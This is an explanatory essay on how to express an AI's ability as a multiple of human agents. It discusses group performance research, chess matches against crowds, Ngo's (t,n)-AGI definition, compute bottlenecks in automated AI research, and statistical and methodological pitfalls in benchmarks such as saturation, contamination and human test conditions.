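We can compare A with B without a unit of intelligence by counting how many Bs, or how many hours of B's time, it takes to match A. But people and hours aren't always interchangeable. Ten people can mark a pile of exam papers ten times as fast as one person, but they can't learn the violin ten times as fast. So if A is as good as ten Bs, A isn't necessarily as good as one B who has ten times as long. We can convert one multiplier into another only where extra people, extra time and extra ability have the same effect.

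### Collective and quality superintelligence

Two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence correspond to more minds and better minds. A collective superintelligence has many members, like a company or a scientific field, and is best at work they can divide and do in parallel. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do things people can't, even if it is no faster at the things they can do. Bostrom compares its advantage to the one people have over other animals. Adding more dogs like Vinge's would not help them learn algebra.

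One faster person can usually replace several slower ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who is ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The fast person can also do ten people's work one job after another, without meetings. Organisations can be as slow as a single member. If somebody steals chewing gum from a large shop, the response is no faster than the nearest employee's. The main exception is that ten people may know different things and try different approaches.

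### How results combine

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' results combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe three of the types, and University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a lecture outline, includes a fourth, compensatory tasks:

| Type of task | What the group can achieve | Example | Effect of adding people |
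|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum of the members' results | Pulling a weight | Grows in proportion |
| Disjunctive | Best member's result | Solving a puzzle | Grows more and more slowly |
| Compensatory | Average of the members' estimates | Guessing a weight | Errors partly cancel |
| Conjunctive | Weakest member's result | Climbing on one rope | Falls |

On additive tasks, a multiplier converts easily into people or time. If A marks 100 papers a day and B marks ten, A is worth ten Bs for a day or one B for ten days. On conjunctive tasks, where every member must succeed, adding people makes success less likely. If each climber has a 90% chance of getting past an overhang, all seven members of a party get past it only 48% of the time. No group of such climbers, whatever its size, is as likely to succeed as one climber with a 95% chance.

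Disjunctive tasks matter most for the idea of a better mind, because one success is enough. If each person independently succeeds with probability p, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 69, this comes to 50%, so 69 people who each have a 1% chance of solving a problem match one person who has a 50% chance. The number is larger than 50, the ratio of the two chances, because several of the 69 will sometimes solve the same problem, which is no better than one of them solving it.

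| B's chance of success | Bs needed to match a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| One in a million | 693,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

One person who makes 69 independent attempts also has a 50% chance of success, so in this case more time can replace more people. But one person's attempts often aren't independent, because someone who fails may try the same approach again.

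Copies of an AI model have this problem too. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of problems. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving each problem, 69 copies will together solve about half of them. If every copy solves the same 1%, 69 copies will still solve only 1%.

The formula also assumes that the group recognises a right answer when a member finds it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment with three-person US Air Force crews. When the pilot had the right answer before the discussion, one crew in ten failed to adopt it, compared with a third of crews when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

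### People who fail alone and succeed together

In 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, compared the results with the formula:

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Groups predicted to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
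| Three couples cross a river | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals cross a river | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Discs on a tower | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

The formula fits the first and third puzzles well enough, given how few groups there were. On the second, all 21 people working alone failed, but three groups succeeded. Some of this may be luck, since 21 failures don't prove that p is zero. Lorge and Solomon estimated that if groups succeed only when one member could have solved the whole puzzle, a gap this large has a probability of about 3%.

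Their alternative explanation is that a puzzle has stages and different members solve different stages. Suppose 10% of people can do only the first half of a puzzle, another 10% can do only the second half, and everyone else can do neither. Nobody can solve it alone, but a team of n people succeeds whenever it includes both types, which happens with probability 1 − 2 × 0.9^n + 0.8^n. For a team of 12, that is 50%. So "no number is enough" applies to people who work separately. A team can solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone, as long as each step has a member who can do it.

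AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys seven studies of groups and individuals, including Shaw's. Groups mostly did better. They completed mazes faster and with fewer wrong turns, and they beat individuals at solving crosswords, though not at making them. Adding people didn't always help. In a version of "twenty questions", groups of four did no better than pairs. In a study of lie detection, groups that had worked together before beat newly formed ones, which earlier research had found no better than individuals.

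A group of four that beats one person may still be worth fewer than four people. Researchers can test this by comparing the group with four people who work separately and pool their results. In such brainstorming experiments, the groups rarely produced as many ideas as the people working separately, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. The groups' ideas weren't better on average either.

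### The world against Kasparov and Carlsen

Two chess matches seem to test directly how many ordinary players equal a champion. In each, anyone could take up to a day to vote on the World team's next move, and the team played the move with the most votes.

| | Garry Kasparov, 1999 | Magnus Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | More than 50,000 | 143,000 |
| Votes on a typical move | About 5,000 | About 16,000 |
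| Official coaches | 4 | 5 |
| Length | 62 moves, four months | 32 moves, six and a half weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

Neither result shows how many independent voters it would take to match a champion, because most voters relied on experts. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90% to 95% of the voters in Kasparov's game saw only the moves the coaches proposed. A core of 10 to 20 regular analysts worked on an online bulletin board. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, kept a public record of possible moves and the best replies, and the World chose her recommendation every time from move 10 to move 50.

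Nielsen argues in *Kasparov versus the World* that this coordination made the World stronger than any of its members. Anatoly Karpov, another former champion, had easily beaten an earlier, less organised World team. A commenter replies that Krush and a few grandmasters did the work, and that the bad votes were harmless because they were spread over many moves. Microsoft, the host, reported that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Both explanations could be true, since a few experts could have done most of the analysis and still needed Krush to collect it and win the vote.

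Bad votes do more harm when many voters choose the same bad move. In Carlsen's game against the World, 35% voted on move five for a move that would have lost a piece, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. It came within 700 votes of winning, so about 350 people switching their votes could have selected it. The match's host, Chess.com, had predicted in *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, and by a wide margin, but the World forced a draw (Michigan Public, 2025). This was a single game, played under Freestyle rules, in which the pieces start in a partly random order. Estimating how many players together equal Carlsen would require many games against teams of different sizes, without coaches.

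The multiple also depends on who Kasparov is compared with. The same commenter guesses that two clearly weaker grandmasters, analysing together and playing one move a day, would have had an even chance against him, and that three would have been favourites. If so, Kasparov was equal to about two such grandmasters, though perhaps no number of beginners voting without advice could have matched him.

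More time also seems to narrow the gap between players. The commenter could play blindfolded at normal speed and beat people rated 1,000 points lower, but found them much harder to beat at one move a day. A 1,000-point lead implies odds of about 300 to 1 at normal speed. With a day per move, both players can look up openings and try out moves on a board, which helps the weaker one more. This is one player's experience, and both sides had the extra time, so it doesn't show how much more time a weaker player would need to match a stronger one playing at normal speed.

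### Ngo's two numbers

The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats the number of people and the time they have as separate variables in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI has to beat them at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at writing large programs or making scientific discoveries. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

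This definition gives a clear meaning to being smarter than everyone combined, as in Masayoshi Son's 2023 prediction, without adding up people's intelligence. The AI can take any amount of time, so its speed doesn't count. METR's time horizons also use human working time, but they measure which tasks an AI can complete, whereas Ngo asks whether it does them better than experts.

The number of people and the time they have can't always be combined into one number. Suppose system X beats 1,000 people who have an hour but loses to two people who have a month, and system Y does the reverse. Counted in hours of human work, X has beaten 1,000 hours and Y only about 320, so X seems three times as smart. But Y may be able to write an operating system, which 1,000 people could hardly begin in an hour.

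One objection to Ngo's definition is that experts bring years of learning to every task. A commenter points out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer in one second questions about string theory that no AI of the time could answer at all. Ngo considers it unfair to choose questions that one expert happens to have studied, and would count the studying as a longer task. Another commenter notes that becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, so a one-year AGI might still be unable to learn a new profession. Ngo thinks that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be broken into smaller parts. But in mathematics, finding the right parts is often the hardest step, and more people to work on them won't help until somebody has found them.

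### More AI researchers or better ones

The question matters in practice to AI companies, which could soon run huge numbers of AI researchers at high speed. Whether this would greatly speed up progress depends partly on computing power, which the researchers need to run experiments.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and computing power C have equal weight, a standard formula is

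output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens to research output if the amount of labour grows and computing power stays the same:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the output | 266 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |

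The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law with half of the work as a bottleneck, and the row for 1 gives the same square root as Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies, and the result depends heavily on the model. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. When the model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, σ is close to zero. A thousand times as many researchers could therefore produce hundreds of times as much progress or no more than before. The paper acknowledges that its data on wages and computing power are limited.

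Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, defend a large effect with three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They are also all world-class, while SlowCorp's staff are worse than NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp's progress. If having fewer and slower researchers reduces progress that much, having more and faster ones should increase it a lot.

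The argument is suggestive, but the second step doesn't follow from the first, because a shortage of researchers can slow progress severely even if a surplus adds almost nothing. Counting all staff, NormalCorp has about 260 times SlowCorp's working time, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's. Suppose the first step multiplies progress by exactly ten. If progress is proportional to some fixed power of working time, the second step multiplies it by about 25. But if σ is 0.5, and we choose the weights to give the same tenfold first step, the second step adds less than 4%.

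Much therefore depends on whether extra researchers can make do with smaller experiments. In the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's post, one participant says that if computing power is a hard bottleneck, researchers must at some point learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size. Another finds this implausible. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI labour could help by catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising experiments early and designing better ones. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, about twice the earlier pace, is at the bottom of that range, though people still supervised the work.

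Computing power for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour, data and computing power for training. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers limits on how much research can happen at the same time. A mild limit would slow an explosion of progress and a strict one would prevent it. Epoch AI notes that AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more of them.

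*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model. In the model, better technology yields more AI research labour from the same computing power and lets AI take over more of the tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. In a simplified version, research consists of ten equally large tasks, all needed in fixed proportions. If AI can do eight of them in any quantity, people can move to the other two and do five times as much of each. Research is then five times as fast, and even a million more copies of the AI would not speed it up further. A better AI that can also do a ninth task would let people put all their time into the tenth, making research ten times as fast as it was without AI.

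*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a formula without a hard ceiling, for technology as a whole:

growth rate of technology = α × (C^γ × P^(1 − γ))^λ × A^(−β).

C is the amount of cognitive labour, P is physical labour and equipment, A is the level of technology, and the other letters are constants. If γ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, multiplying cognitive labour by 1,000 multiplies the growth rate by 1,000^0.3, or about eight. The last term means growth gets harder as technology advances.

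Some historical evidence supports such diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that from 1800 to 2000 the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while significant advances per scientist fell by about as much. The commenter concludes that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, and adds that we have far more trained composers than 18th-century Vienna but not a thousand Mozarts. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says each experiment had to be much more complicated than the last. If problems have become harder, total output could stay level even though every extra scientist helps, and returning to the number of scientists in 1700 would greatly slow progress.

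### One agent, five tasks

Suppose A is an AI and B is a typical human analyst. The table compares them on five tasks. The last two columns show how many Bs would match A in the same time and how much longer one B working alone would need.

| Task | A compared with B | Direct ratio | Number of Bs | Time for one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking exam papers | 100 a day against 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 times |
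| Finding a proof in a day | 65% chance against 1% | 65 | 105 | 105 times |
| Forecasting inflation | A quarter of B's squared error | 4 | 16 | Never |
| Learning a programming language | 10 hours of practice against 100 | 10 | None | 10 times |
| Having an idea that is beyond B | Sometimes against never | Infinite | None | Never |

All three multipliers are equal for the exam papers, because the work is easy to divide and B does it as well as A. For the proof, A makes ten attempts a day, each with a 10% chance of success, and B makes one a day with a 1% chance. The multipliers for people and time are equal if all attempts are independent, but both are larger than the direct ratio.

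Of the next two tasks, forecasting needs more people and learning the programming language needs more time. The table assumes that different Bs' forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.2, so 16 Bs match A. One B's repeated forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, like one visitor's guesses in the Dutch casino, so no number of them would match A. One B will learn the programming language in 100 hours, but ten Bs who practise for ten hours each will all still be beginners.

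A company that only needs exam papers marked can replace A with ten Bs. But if it needs a report that requires all five tasks, no number of Bs can produce it, however long they have, unless several of them can each supply part of the missing idea.

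## Problems that every test of a multiplier meets

Even when work divides as easily as marking exam papers, a tester has to decide who counts as one B. That choice can change n more than tenfold. METR timed its own staff on small changes to software they maintained, and timed hired professionals who didn't know the code on the same changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the results:

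| Change | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 5.7 |
| Half of a two-part request | 5 | 69 | 14 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 |

An AI that creates the missing folder in one minute is 81 times as fast as the contractor but only five times as fast as the maintainer, who is probably among the best people alive at working on that code. If B is the median adult, who can't program, n is infinite. If that adult first spends 1,000 hours learning to program, n is about 60,000 for the first change and far less for later ones.

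The choice of B also affects which tasks seem hard. Writing the comments took the maintainer five minutes, but the AI models of the time failed in about 30 attempts. Contractors' times predicted the models' success better than maintainers' times, and METR's time horizons are mostly in contractor time. In maintainer time, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon might be only two to eight hours. This estimate assumes that the ratio of contractor to maintainer time stays the same for much longer tasks, which is doubtful because anyone who works on a project for a week gets to know the code.

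Trained professionals are usually the most practical choice for B. There are many of them, so a tester can average their results, and they succeed often enough to give a finite n. The best living expert is one person, whose result may depend on having a good or bad day.

### Tests that are too easy

If A answers every question correctly, the test gives only a lower bound on n. Suppose B gets 10% of questions wrong and A answers 100 without a mistake. An agent that errs 3% of the time would do this about once in 20 tries. So we can be fairly confident that A errs less than 3% of the time and that n, the ratio of their error rates, is at least 3.3, but it could be a million. To show that n is at least 1,000, A would have to answer about 30,000 questions in a row correctly. The answer key would also have to be nearly perfect. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a flawless A would appear to err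 0.1% of the time, and n would come out at about 100.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, but the new set became too easy within weeks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, extending much further above the estimate than below it. Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and few were left.

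Examiners can set questions they couldn't solve themselves by starting from the answer. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but finding the primes from their product would take standard methods far longer than a lifetime. The examiner picks the primes, shows A only the product and checks A's answer against the original pair. An examiner can also hide a subtle bug in a working program, or invent a law of physics and ask A to work it out from simulated data. C-test ONE uses this method for sequence questions, and its hardest question is well beyond what GPT-5.6 Sol can usually solve.

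The examiner still has to check that the question is as hard as it looks. A Rubik's cube scrambled with 1,000 random turns is no harder to solve than one scrambled with 100, because every position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. The question must also have only one right answer, or the examiner must have a way to recognise any right answer.

Many important tasks, such as choosing a research project, have no known answer to grade against, so METR's staff judge some work themselves. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades only rank the models, so they show progress but can't give a multiplier.

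### Dividing by a small number

A ratio is unreliable when B's score is small compared with its error. Suppose A scores 10 ± 1 and B scores 1 ± 0.3. The best estimate of n is 10, but it could be as low as 9/1.3 = 6.9 or as high as 11/0.7 = 15.7. Both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 95% range for n is about 7.5 to 14.5.

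Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from B. For small errors, the relative error of a ratio is roughly

√(A's relative error² + B's relative error²) = √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

Even if we knew A's score exactly, n could be anywhere from 7.7 to 14.3. If B scored 1 ± 1, n would have no upper limit. A tester who can take more measurements should therefore take them on B, even though people are usually more curious about A.

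A multiplier is uncertain when the lower score comes from only a few successes, as in the Remote Labor Index. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, a ratio of 6.4, but the 2025 score represents only six of 240 projects. If we treat the two results as separate random samples, the 95% range for the ratio is about 3 to 15. The uncertainty is worse for very large multipliers. If A solves 500 of 1,000 problems and B solves one, n is 500, but the data are compatible with anything from 90 to almost 20,000.

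More data would reduce these errors, but not those that come from the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the most extreme case, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours would instead have horizons of 7.8 hours and 3 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%.

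### Hundreds of forecasts

Forecasting comparisons need many questions because luck affects every score. A tester can reduce the effect of luck by giving A and B the same questions and comparing their Brier scores on each one. Suppose A's true average score is 0.02 better than B's, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over N questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√N, so the tester needs 400 questions for A's advantage to equal two standard errors.

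By convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that:

0.02 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2/√N, so N = (2.8 × 0.2/0.02)² = 784.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 125 |
| 0.02 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 3,136 |

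The 2024 experiment that compared 12 language models with a human crowd had 31 questions. If its differences varied as much as this, it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.1. That is the difference between the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50% and a score of 0.15.

Large equivalent group sizes are even harder to tell apart. In the earlier example about rain, a group of 1,000 scored only 0.001 better than a group of ten. Their forecasts are so similar that the difference between their scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Even so, showing that the larger group is better would take about 7,000 questions.

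These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one war may all depend on the same battle. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 2.8 times as many questions, about 2,200 instead of 784.

The tester also has to wait for the answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the Good Judgment Project's approach as asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. At 100 questions every nine months, 784 questions would take almost six years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then. The tester could finish sooner by asking more questions at once, or by asking about events in the next week, but skill at short-term forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at long-term forecasting. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, the correlation between short-term and long-term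 calibration was 0.53. Calibration measures whether, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Another shortcut is to score forecasters immediately by how close they are to the group's consensus. Among 175 people who forecast 11 events, these scores correlated 0.66 with accuracy on the same events and 0.44 with accuracy on different ones. This may help find good forecasters, but it is useless for measuring a large multiplier, because an agent much better than the crowd would often disagree with it and score badly even when it was right.

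### The same people under different conditions

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, show how much the conditions of a test can matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten AI benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers and varied what people saw. The last column compares people's errors with those of an imaginary AI that gets 75% right:

| What people saw | Correct | Errors compared with the AI's |
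|---|---|---|
| Image for 0.08 seconds, then the question | 66.9% | 1.3 times as many |
| Question, then the image for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% | 1.25 times |
| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% | 0.97 times |
| Question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% | 0.76 times |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took their time. Restoring the original answer options on some of the questions lowered people's accuracy by another 16 to 21 points.

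Published human scores can differ even more. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 99% in the original report but at most 61% in Kang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the details were too small to see on the screen. An AI that scored 90% would make about ten times as many errors as the first group and about a quarter as many as the second. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different formats and question sets. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 benchmark reports and found that about half had no human score and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

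How people are paid can also affect the multiple. When METR calculated a time horizon for its contractors as if they were an AI, it got about 1.5 hours, although it paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast, so they could earn more by guessing, or by giving up on a hard task and starting another. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 27 times as long as 1.5 hours but only five times as long as eight. An hourly wage gives people less reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues paid their developers $150 an hour both with and without AI, so the wage probably had little effect on the ratio.

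Some of the measured time may have little to do with the task. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer. An AI that reads the instructions in a second would look much faster even if it took as long as a person to do the task itself. Tools can instead make people look better. METR let people use AI on some of its longest tasks, which may have raised the human scores.

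For an AI, the test conditions include the software around it and how much text it may produce. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% with another. METR chooses software for each model by trying it on a separate set of practice tasks, and checks whether the limit on text was high enough. A model is then less likely to fail because of a poor set-up. But if A's set-up is adjusted for a week and B gets only a page of instructions, part of n comes from the difference in preparation.

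### Questions that A has seen before

A test's questions and answers may have been in an AI's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose A and B can each solve 10% of new problems, but A has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. A scores 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37%, so it seems 3.7 times as good as B. If both could solve 60% of new problems, A would score 72% and seem only 1.2 times as good. Contamination therefore distorts n most on hard tests, where B's score is low.

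Evidence of contamination varies between models and tests. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models did about equally well on both. Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle in which AI systems do very well on a benchmark, researchers replace it, and the replacement leaks into training data.

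METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. It also tested three models on changes to its own software that were too recent and too private for the models to have seen. The results were consistent with the models' success on METR's usual tasks that take contractors a similar amount of time. This is mildly reassuring, but METR had only about half a dozen such changes, too few to reveal a moderate effect from models having seen the usual tasks before.

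Fresh questions are the best protection against remembered ones, as long as they are equally hard. Tests of people need them too, since a mathematician who remembers a competition problem can solve it much faster than one who doesn't.

### How to state a multiplier

Reporting standards for AI tests already cover much of the necessary information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took the human version, their qualifications and resources, and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports with this standard and recommends that developers give more example questions and more detail on how they got the models to perform.

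For a multiplier, the essentials are the measure, the reference agent, the task set, the conditions and the error range. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors can serve as an example, with the maintainers as A:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Time to hand in a change, as a direct ratio; geometric mean over the changes |
| Reference agent | Professional programmers hired by METR who didn't know the project |
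| Task set | Four small changes to one of METR's software projects |
| Conditions | Contractors worked on an unfamiliar project; maintainers marked the work, and one contractor's change wasn't good enough to use |
| Error range | n = 12, with a 95% range of 5 to 29 based on the spread between the four changes |

The conditions show that the contractors didn't always reach the same quality as the maintainers. Leaving out the unusable change raises n to 16.

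Alexandr Wang's "1000x" uses humans as the reference agent and every field as the task set. To test it, we would still need to know which humans to use, what to measure in each field, under what conditions, and whether a result of 700x would be close enough.
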